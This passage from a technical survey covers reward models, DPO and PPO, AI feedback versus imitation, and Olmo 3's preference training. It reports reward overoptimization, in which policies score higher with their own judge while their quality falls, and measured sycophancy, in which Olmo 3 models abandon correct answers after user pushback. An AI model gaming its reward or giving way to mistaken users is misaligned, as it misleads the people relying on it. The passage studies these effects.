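RewardBench tests how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The SFT model averaged 56.8 on the full set of benchmarks, so training with any of the four reward models improved it. But the gap between the best and worst reward models was 4.5 points in best-of-16 and only 1.2 points in PPO. The reward model with the smallest best-of-16 gain gave the second-best PPO result. The gains in the two columns are not strictly comparable, because the best-of-16 figures cover only the benchmarks that require longer answers.

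The 70B UltraFeedback reward model's advantage over the 13B version came mostly from grade-school math, where PPO reached 58% with the 70B model and 53% with the 13B. Results also depended on the training prompts. With prompts from the math benchmark's own training set, the 70B reward models raised accuracy from 46% to as much as 62%. The 13B UltraFeedback model did worse on prompts from outside UltraFeedback.

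Ivison and colleagues also compared DPO and PPO by training models with each method on the same five preference datasets. PPO averaged 0.7 points higher, a small but statistically significant difference. It was better by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but worse by 2.5 on truthfulness. PPO-trained models were more likely to write out their reasoning on math problems, which may explain part of the gain.

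The choice of preference data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. On UltraFeedback, the best of these datasets, switching to PPO raised the average from 61.0 to 62.2. Ivison and colleagues therefore recommend PPO with a large reward model for the best results, but the gain is small enough that many open-model developers accept slightly lower scores and use DPO, which is simpler.

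### Scores that are too close together

Better ranking may not lead to better training, partly because PPO and similar algorithms learn from differences between scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this through reward variance, the average squared distance between an output's score and the mean score for its prompt. The average covers outputs sampled from the policy, so the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

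Suppose a policy writes four answers equally often, and two reward models score them on the same overall scale.

| Answer | True quality | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.52 | 0.9 |

Model A ranks all six pairs correctly, while model B gets two of them wrong. With enough samples, best-of-N returns answer 4 with model A and answer 3 with model B. But the variance is 0.000125 for model A and 0.205 for model B. If each answer's probability has its own adjustable weight, a small policy gradient step with model B raises true quality 34 times as much as the same step with model A. Training with model B quickly moves the policy away from the two bad answers, but if it continues long enough, the policy settles on answer 3. Training with model A would eventually lead the policy to answer 4.

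Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. A variance 1,000 times lower can therefore make training take at least ten times as long, however accurate the reward model is. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one, and that which of two reward models works better can depend on the initial policy. The last two proofs assume, as in the example, that each output has its own adjustable weight, which is not true of a real language model.

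Multiplying all scores by a constant would fix model A in the example, and developers often put scores on a common scale. Such rescaling doesn't help if a reward model separates answers clearly on some prompts but gives nearly equal scores on the prompts that matter. GRPO helps in that case by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but this also magnifies any noise in the nearly equal scores. Training on log F, the rank-based reward that reproduces best-of-N, also avoids the problem because, without ties, its variance over the reference policy's outputs is exactly 1 on every prompt, whichever reward model supplies the ranking.

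To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with several reward models and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. One training reward was a version of ArmoRM compressed to have low variance while keeping the same ranking. It was perfectly accurate, but it raised the gold score more slowly than less accurate proxy reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxies worked better than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the proxies' gains leveled off sooner than ArmoRM's and sometimes reversed.

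After one epoch, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, partly because the artificially compressed model was included. High variance alone was not enough either. One small public reward model had the highest variance for every policy tested, and its own scores rose the most, but it was too inaccurate for the gold score to rise with them.

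Accuracy also depended on the source of the test pairs. A reward model trained only on other models' outputs ranked 76% of pairs from other models correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the policy itself. One trained only on the policy's outputs ranked 63% of pairs from other models correctly and 66% of pairs from the policy. A standard benchmark would favor the first reward model, but reward models of that kind trained the policy poorly and tended to cause overoptimization.

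### Benchmark scores and the origin of the reward model

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench, and checked how well its scores predict a reward model's performance at decoding time and in training. The new benchmark has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, math, safety, relevance and questions with several right answers. On most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25% on these.

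Benchmark scores were a good guide to how well reward models selected answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers for each prompt from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average best-of-16 result was 0.87.

They then ran PPO with 17 of the reward models, starting each run from the same SFT model, which averaged 54.1 on the final tests. The table below shows four of these reward models to illustrate the pattern. Best-of-16 and PPO results come from different sets of tasks, so scores can only be compared within a column.

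| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu 3 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu 3 and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The last reward model was the best of the 17 at selection but improved the policy by only 0.4 points in PPO. The first reward model scored 23 points lower on the benchmark but improved the policy by 6.1 points. Very low benchmark scores did predict bad training. A reward model that scored 6.1 on the benchmark reduced the policy's average to 38.0. But among reward models that matched the policy and its prompts, those that scored from about 50 to 69 all produced nearly the same PPO result.

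The gains were smaller when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Even a small difference between the model lines can reduce the gains, since Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both started from the same pretrained model. Changing the KL penalty did not close the gap. The experiments do not establish why the origin of the reward model matters so much.

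A reward model can still improve a policy that started from a different model. Starling's reward model came from Llama 2-Chat and its policy from Mistral 7B, and training improved the policy's chat scores. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model and prompts, rather than use the finished reward model.

Other studies also suggest that benchmark scores can be misleading when choosing a reward model for training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on prompts from the policy's training set was a much better guide than accuracy on RewardBench 2 to which reward model would train best.

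### Generative judges that reason and judges that don't

Most of these experiments used reward models that output a single number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) examined the same question for judges that write their verdicts as text. It focused on creative writing, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

They first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the gold judge, to pick the story with more votes in 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories. It picked correctly in 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label other pairs of stories and trained smaller Qwen3 judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels. They trained two versions of each smaller judge, one with SFT to give only a verdict and one with GRPO to reason before giving its verdict.

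The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. At 4 billion parameters, for example, GRPO raised accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%.

Raychev and colleagues then used both kinds of judge to train Qwen3 policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the training program discarded the pair if the two verdicts canceled out. Every ten steps, the gold judge compared the policy's stories with other stories. The results are Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

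| Policy | Judge | Lead of verdict-only judge at peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight settings, and the interval for their lead excludes zero in five of them. Their average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The intervals cover only uncertainty about the recorded comparisons. Raychev and colleagues ran each setting once, so results could vary more between runs than these intervals reflect.

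The same reversal appeared between two checkpoints of a single judge. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 79.2% accuracy on fixed test pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step checkpoint trained a better policy.

One run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and reasoning judge shows overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. On average, policies trained with reasoning judges lost 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained with verdict-only judges. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest policy peaked earliest, at about step 130.

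Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. The 14-billion-parameter judge gave the 4-billion-parameter policy the best results among verdict-only judges, but among reasoning judges the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. A weaker KL penalty, which lets the policy move further from the reference policy, also raised the gold rating over the range tested.

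The main caveat is that the gold standard is itself a verdict-only Qwen3 judge trained by SFT, like the judges that came out ahead, so it may share their preferences. Its 79% accuracy was measured on stories by people, not on stories by a policy optimized against a similar judge. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with the verdict-only judge began with the same line, which readers might like much less than the gold judge did.

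Raychev and colleagues checked two settings with another model, Qwen3-235B, which preferred the verdict-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons. This is too close to half to confirm the advantage. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning caused the difference.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the opposite. With 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judges, policies trained by non-reasoning judges ended with very low gold scores, while those trained by reasoning judges peaked higher and declined less. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model. In both studies, the judges that worked more like the gold standard trained policies that scored better against it, so neither study settles whether reasoning judges train better policies by human standards.

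Reward models with similar benchmark accuracy can differ in how well they train a policy. *R-Align* (2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar scores on three benchmarks, and used each to train the same Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

### From a decoding-time test to a training run

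Before training with a reward model that has worked well in best-of-N, developers should check how accurately it ranks pairs of outputs from the policy they plan to train, using the prompts they plan to train on. They should also check how much its scores vary among outputs for the same prompt. If those scores are nearly equal, rewards based on ranks are a sensible alternative to raw scores.

If the reward model comes from another model family or was trained on different prompts than the policy, it may be better to train a new one from the policy's own SFT model. The new model may train a better policy even if it scores lower on a public benchmark, as in Malik and colleagues' experiments. Trying more than one checkpoint of the reward model may also help, since the most accurate one may not be the best for training.

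The most informative test is a short training run with frequent checkpoints, each evaluated by people or by checking whether its answers are correct. A different judge model is cheaper than people, but it may share the reward model's mistakes. The developer should keep the checkpoint that does best in this independent evaluation, even if the reward is still rising, because neither the reward nor the KL divergence can show when quality has peaked.

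If quality starts to fall early, new comparisons between the current policy's outputs are likely to help more than additional comparisons of the original kind. Gao and colleagues estimate that retraining the reward model at k evenly spaced points along the way would add β · d · log k to the final gold score. This assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds, which they did not test. If short runs bring no improvement, the developer can keep using the reward model for best-of-N, where it has already worked.

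## What AI feedback has added to open models

A developer who can use a strong model as a judge can also have it answer the training prompts, then run SFT on those answers. Preference training on AI feedback is worth the extra steps only if it improves a policy more than this imitation does. Scores from before and after preference training, such as Starling's, don't show whether it does, because SFT on better answers might have raised them just as much.

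### The case for imitation

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. GPT-3.5 had written the original answers. The researchers had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same prompts, then trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

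To train with AI feedback, they first ran SFT on a teacher model's answers to only 10% of the prompts, because more SFT data had barely improved Llama 7B. For each remaining prompt, they asked GPT-4 to choose the better of two answers, one from the teacher and one from the SFT policy. They then ran DPO on these comparisons. They included a teacher's answer in each pair because this produced better models than comparing two outputs from the policy.

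| SFT answers | AI feedback | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all prompts | None | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, other 90% | Higher than the baseline, in some cases by more than 10 points |
| GPT-4, all prompts | None | As high as with GPT-3.5 answers and GPT-4 feedback, or higher |
| GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, other 90% | Little or no higher than with GPT-4 answers alone |

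Replacing GPT-4 with Claude gave similar results. Sharma and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback in open models came from having a stronger model judge the outputs than the one that wrote the SFT answers. Zephyr was trained this way, with GPT-3.5 Turbo writing its SFT dialogues and GPT-4 scoring its preference data.

GPT-4 labeled the training comparisons and judged AlpacaEval, using the same prompt template for both. Sharma and colleagues expected this to favor AI feedback, which makes the success of imitation more surprising. But it may also favor a policy that imitates GPT-4, if GPT-4 rates answers like its own more highly. They also tried three learning rates for SFT but only one for DPO, which may have put DPO at a disadvantage.

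### Why feedback added so little

Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback than the other models did. One possible explanation is that the base model limits what a policy can learn from feedback. To test whether Llama 7B's own poor outputs were the cause, Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B.

| Policy | DPO on Llama 7B's comparisons | DPO on Mistral 7B's comparisons |
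|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the data moved the win rate by 2.6 points, while changing the policy moved it by more than 23. The main limit was therefore Llama 7B, since its preference data was good enough to train a much better model.

Another explanation is that feedback can't reinforce answers the policy never writes. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible outputs. The teacher's outputs center on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. One policy imitates 500,000 outputs from the teacher. Another learns from 500,000 correctly labeled pairs of the student's outputs, using the exact solution of the RLHF objective with β = 0.1.

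The policy trained on feedback improves on the student but gets a lower average reward than the imitator, because the pairs contain almost no outputs as good as the teacher's. The same lack of coverage limits best-of-N. Lowering β would move the policy further, but would also make it more sensitive to the reward model's errors. If the student sometimes wrote outputs better than the teacher's, feedback could make it better than the teacher, which imitation would not do.

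The simulation fits the experiments with GPT-3.5 as the teacher, where the comparisons contained no GPT-4 answers. It does not explain why feedback added so little when GPT-4 was the teacher, because every comparison then included a GPT-4 answer.

Sharma and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to human feedback, because someone paid to write thousands of answers may not make each one detailed and accurate. A policy can therefore learn to write better answers from human comparisons than from human demonstrations. A language model has no such difficulty writing a good answer, and judging two answers may even take more computation than writing one, because the model has to read both.

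### Olmo 3 and the limits of imitation

The policies in the 2024 study were trained on at most 46,000 short answers before preference training. By late 2025, fully open models used far more supervised fine-tuning data. Olmo 3 7B Think, the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, was trained on about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning generated mostly by two strong open models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

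*Olmo 3* compares two ways of further training a development version of this SFT model, either with more SFT on the chosen outputs from the preference data or with DPO on the full pairs. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen outputs, and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The average covers ten benchmarks, including AIME 2025 (competition math), LiveCodeBench (programming) and IFEval (precise instructions).

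| Model | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 55.8 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| After more SFT on the chosen outputs | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 75.2 |

More SFT lowered the score on all ten benchmarks. DPO raised seven scores and lowered three, with the largest loss on IFEval. Both methods used the same chosen outputs, so the improvement depended on the contrast with the rejected ones.

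The developers suspect that Qwen3 32B's outputs were weaker than the SFT data Olmo 3 had already been trained on, although Qwen3 32B scored 13 points higher than the Olmo 3 policy on these benchmarks. Differences in filtering may also have mattered. For the original SFT data, the developers had checked many code answers with tests and verified that answers followed precise instructions. They filtered the chosen outputs only for topic and for mentions of other models' identities. The result doesn't establish why imitation had stopped helping.

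### Preference training before reinforcement learning

Olmo 3's next stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which most rewards come from programs that check math answers, run code or test whether an output follows the instructions. The developers tested whether DPO was still useful before this stage by running 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from the SFT model and another 1,000 from the DPO model.

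| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points to the average, and RLVR alone added 1.8. Together they added 4.0, so most of DPO's benefit remained after reinforcement learning. RLVR also more than made up for the loss on IFEval.

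The model that started from DPO finished 2.2 points ahead of the one that started from SFT. About a third of this lead came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and these scores come from a single evaluation run. The model that started from SFT was ahead on two of the ten benchmarks, but by half a point or less.

DPO also made the model more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. Reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct answer only if the policy sometimes produces one, so this improvement may explain why the DPO model was a better starting point. It also suggests that DPO did more than make the model's existing best answers more frequent.

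### The size of the contrast

Olmo 3 Instruct provides more evidence that the contrast between chosen and rejected answers matters. Its developers first tried to improve the preference data from OLMo 2 by using a newer GPT judge and newer models to write the answers, but this didn't help. They suspected that every answer was now so good that the two hardly differed, so they made the rejected answers worse.

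| Preference data for DPO | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and newer models | 55.4 |
| Weak models added to the pool | 56.3 |
| Lowest-scoring answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Delta learning only, Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Delta learning and judged pairs | 60.4 |

Adding weak models and always rejecting the worst answer improved the average by 2.0 points without making the chosen answers better. Combining judged pairs with delta learning gave the best result, but about two-thirds of its lead over delta learning alone came from one reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

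In tests with delta pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and a logic benchmark rose up to about 75,000–100,000 pairs, then leveled off or fell, while AIME 2024 scores were still rising. The developers therefore tuned the number of pairs, as they did the learning rate.

### How a contrast can teach a stronger model

In Olmo 3, the chosen outputs came from a model stronger than the policy. Geng and colleagues had also tested DPO with chosen outputs that were no better than the policy's own.

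One study trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback after removing all answers from models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the model's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. A second test used the 8B model's own answers as the chosen ones and Llama 3.2 3B's as the rejected ones. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average to 62.7, DPO raised it to 64.3, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gains from DPO were small, but the direction of the preference consistently mattered.

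SFT pulls the policy toward everything in the chosen answer, including its mistakes. DPO responds to the difference between the two answers, so mistakes that both contain have much less influence. The simple classifier that Geng and colleagues analyzed shows when this is enough to improve a stronger model. Let α₀ be the cosine of the angle between the student's direction and the correct one, and let α_c and α_r be the same for the chosen and rejected teachers. A cosine of 1 means perfect accuracy and 0 means guessing. A small training step improves the student if

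(α_c − α_r) · (1 − α₀²) − α₀ · s > 0,

where s measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors matches the student's own error.

Suppose the student is right 80% of the time, the chosen teacher 70% and the rejected teacher 60%. Their cosines are about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, so the first part of the formula is 0.3 · 0.36 = 0.108. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, s is zero and the student improves, even though both teachers are less accurate than it is. But if the chosen teacher has the same error as the student and the rejected teacher's error is unrelated, s is 0.48. The total is −0.28, so the student gets worse.

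The possible gain depends on how much the teachers' errors overlap. When all three models' errors are unrelated, the student can improve by only about 0.2 percentage points. If the teachers' errors point in the same direction, they largely cancel, and the student can reach about 87%. This may be one reason two models of different sizes from the same family work well as a pair. With unrelated errors, a student that trains for too long eventually falls to about 58%, below both teachers.

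A language model is far more complicated than this classifier, so the numbers don't predict the gain from a real preference dataset.

### When imitation works and when preference training adds more

The results for imitation and contrast are compatible because they come from models at different stages of training. Sharma and colleagues started with base models, for which GPT-4's answers were a large improvement over the usual SFT data. The Olmo 3 developers started with a model that had already learned from millions of strong answers.

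An experiment by Geng and colleagues connects the two cases. They trained the Tülu 3 8B SFT model on outputs from Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. SFT helped only when the outputs came from a model stronger than the policy, and stronger models helped more. This agrees with the 2024 result. But DPO with the 3-billion-parameter model's outputs as the chosen responses helped more than SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's outputs. The Tülu policy had already learned from answers by people and GPT-4o, so it may have had less to gain from imitation.

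The studies also used different kinds of benchmarks. A model can do well on AlpacaEval by adopting the style of the judge, GPT-4, whereas most of the Olmo 3 benchmarks have correct answers. Contrast may therefore improve reasoning without making answers more appealing to GPT-4 than imitation would.

These results suggest that developers should start with SFT on the best answers available, especially if the existing SFT data comes from a weak model. Preference training is more likely to help once further SFT no longer does and the pairs contain a useful contrast. A large gap is not always enough, as the experiments with GPT-4 as both teacher and judge showed. Curci and colleagues also found that some fixed pairs made a smaller OLMo model slightly worse. The simplest check is to compare SFT on the chosen outputs with DPO on the full pairs, starting both from the same policy.

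Preference training can also help when there is no stronger model to imitate. Lee and colleagues, for example, improved a policy using feedback from a labeler the same size as the policy.

### Alongside rewards from checkable answers

Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, divides post-training (all training after a model has learned to predict text) into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the format and basic instruction following. Preference training mostly improves style, and Lambert expects a smaller gain in capability from it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves performance on tasks with checkable answers.

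Olmo 3 suggests that this gain can be substantial. DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's score on a set of math problems from 65.1 to 79.6, and its AlpacaEval score from 21.8 to 43.3. RLVR then raised the math score to 87.3, while the AlpacaEval score fell to 40.9. These scores come from successive training stages, so they don't show how much of the gain would have come from SFT on the chosen outputs.

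Preference training can also prepare a model for RLVR by making its answers shorter. For chat prompts, the Olmo 3 developers kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This filter lowered some math scores after DPO, but the 7-billion-parameter model performed better after reinforcement learning. The developers suspect that a more concise model made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per answer.

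Developers use AI feedback again in the reinforcement learning stage, to grade outputs on tasks that programs can't check. About a fifth of the 105,000 prompts for Olmo 3 Think were general chat. For these, Qwen3 32B scored each output from 0 to 1, sometimes after comparing it with a reference answer. NVIDIA used a judge in a similar way for Nemotron 3 Nano.

The judge's reward seems to help preserve skills that checkable rewards don't measure. When the developers trained only on precise instructions, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose. Training on all the tasks together gave similar IFEval scores without this drop. The developers credit the judge's reward, but the mixture also added math and code.

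*Olmo 3* also reports that removing the KL penalty did not cause overoptimization. Programs checked the responses to about four-fifths of the prompts, so this result may not hold for training that relies mainly on an AI judge.

### Open recipes from 2026

The Olmo 3 developers released the data, code and checkpoints for every stage, so others can repeat these comparisons. Later open releases vary in how much they reveal about preference training.

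In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe two Japanese and English reasoning models trained with SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning. For each DPO prompt, the SFT model generated four answers, and the open model gpt-oss-120b scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen output and the lowest-scoring one the rejected output. For helpfulness, the developers kept only pairs with a top score of at least 7 out of 10 and a gap of at least 2. They also removed pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This left 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

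The same gpt-oss-120b also wrote most of the reasoning and answers for SFT, and the developers kept only the examples it gave full marks. Sharma and colleagues found little benefit from feedback in a similar setup, though here both outputs in each pair came from the policy. The paper gives scores only for the finished models, so it doesn't show how much DPO added. The larger model did better than gpt-oss-20b on Japanese conversations but worse on difficult math and science. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning would have closed that gap.

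Liu and colleagues released the weights, both sets of DPO pairs and the part of the SFT data that licenses allowed them to share. They avoided GPT, Claude and Llama models when creating training data because those models' terms could restrict how others use the results. Using an open judge therefore let them publish the preference data as well as the model.

The startup Reflection AI released the weights of Beam, a model with about 500 billion parameters, in October 2026. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* that the release also included code for fine-tuning the model and tools for measuring how fine-tuning changes its capabilities and safety. The company promised further recipes for self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. These resources help users adapt the finished model, but they don't show whether AI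 feedback helped produce it. According to FutureSearch, Reflection AI published a technical report in November.

### Combining specialist models

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a recipe that combines feedback and imitation. The developers train a separate specialist model for each area, such as math, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each specialist goes through SFT and then GRPO, with reward models designed for its area. A single model then learns from all the specialists through on-policy distillation, which Nemotron-Cascade 2 also used to transfer gains from training with a judge. The paper gives the order of the stages, but reproducing them would also require the training data and reward models.

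The distillation loss is the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_teacher), where π is the student. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, training makes that token less likely.

This loss has a close connection to RLHF. If the reward for an output is log(π_teacher / π_ref) and β is 1, the RLHF objective is

expected log(π_teacher / π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −KL(π ‖ π_teacher).

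The reference policy cancels out, so maximizing this objective is the same as minimizing the distillation loss. On-policy distillation therefore trains the student to imitate the teacher by using the teacher's probabilities as feedback on the student's own outputs.

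## What a trained model takes over from its judge

Preference training teaches a policy whatever distinguishes the chosen outputs from the rejected ones, because a preference label records which output the judge chose but not why. If the chosen outputs are usually longer, more formal or quicker to agree, training rewards length, formality or agreement, even if the judge decided every pair for other reasons.

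### How an unintended preference spreads

Suppose a judge compares two answers to each of five prompts and gives a sensible reason every time.

| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected | Judge's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a dripping tap | 220 words | 120 words | Rejected forgets to turn off the water |
| Explain inflation | 250 words | 150 words | Rejected confuses prices with wages |
| Plan a day in Rome | 300 words | 200 words | Chosen gives opening hours |
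| Summarize a meeting | 180 words | 80 words | Rejected omits a decision |
| Name the capital of Peru | 10 words | 110 words | Rejected adds a false population figure |

The judge did not use length as a criterion, but the longer answer won four times out of five. A reward model based only on length would fit these labels best by adding 1.39 points per 100 words, since σ(1.39) = 0.8. It would add the same amount for 100 repetitive words as for 100 useful ones. If two answers differ by 100 words and were equally likely before training, the ideal RLHF solution makes the longer one 4 times as likely as the shorter one when β is 1, and 16 times when β is 0.5.

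A real reward model can also learn the judge's reasons. But each reason explains only one label, while length explains four labels and is easier to detect. DPO has the same weakness because it learns from the same pairs.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for how far a feature spreads. Suppose a share p of the reference policy's outputs has the feature. The ideal RLHF solution changes that share by

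p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over outputs with the feature, m₀ is the average over outputs without it, and Z is the average over all outputs. If 20% of outputs have the feature, it adds 0.2 to an otherwise constant reward, and β is 0.1, the share rises to 65%. Best-of-N follows the same rule with F(y)^(N−1) in place of exp(r/β), so selection at decoding time spreads unintended preferences too.

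Whether a feature becomes more or less common depends only on which outputs score higher, whatever the reason. Under strong optimization, even a feature with a lower average reward can spread if a few of the outputs that have it score extremely high. If the policy always or never shows a feature, its frequency does not change.

### Agreement with mistaken users in Olmo 3

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user who is wrong. Blank, Ying and colleagues (August 2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used Olmo 3's public checkpoints and data to find out where it arises. They asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that every model in the study could answer. After each correct answer, they challenged the model in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong,"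 and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer.

| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Correct answers abandoned (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| SFT | 12.5% ± 0.6 |
| SFT, then DPO on all pairs | 31.6% ± 0.9 |
| SFT, then DPO on all pairs, then RLVR | 33.0% ± 0.9 |
| SFT, then DPO on judged pairs only | 21.1% ± 0.8 |
| SFT, then DPO on delta pairs only | 38.1% ± 1.0 |
| SFT, then DPO on reversed delta pairs | 0.6% ± 0.1 |
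| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen outputs | 21.3% ± 0.8 |

The rate more than doubled at the DPO stage, and delta learning pairs raised it more than judged pairs did. The intervals account for the number of answers but not for variation between repeated training runs.

In the same test, Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen outputs in the delta pairs, abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers, and Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected outputs, abandoned 0.6%. The trained policy abandoned its correct answers far more often than either model. Similarly, the policy in Geng and colleagues' experiment wrote far more headings than any answer in its training data contained.

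Blank and colleagues then trained 15 policies on outputs from different pairs of models. The log ratio of the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained policies' rates. They chose this measure because the reward that best fits delta pairs is also a log ratio, comparing the chosen model's probability of writing an output with the rejected model's.

Model size alone doesn't explain the result. In the OLMo 2 family, the 7-billion-parameter model gives in more often than the 32-billion-parameter one. Preferring the larger model's outputs left the policy at 11.9%, slightly below the SFT model, while preferring the smaller model's outputs raised it to 17.9%.

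Nothing obvious in the preference data would train a model to give way to the user. Only 4% of the pairs have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 of about 260,000 pairs. A language model that rated every pair found agreement with the user in 5.9% of chosen outputs and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one output endorsed a user's false belief, that output was chosen in 10.6% of cases.

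A reward for agreement in the data, the cause Shapira and colleagues analyze, therefore doesn't explain the increase. Something in how the two models answer ordinary prompts must affect how the policy responds to a challenge, but Blank and colleagues don't identify it.

The test covers only easy factual questions, policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and two families of models. Several challenges order the model to correct itself, so the test partly measures obedience. When the user named a specific wrong option, the SFT model already gave way 97.5% of the time, and DPO did not raise that rate.

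### Brand recommendations

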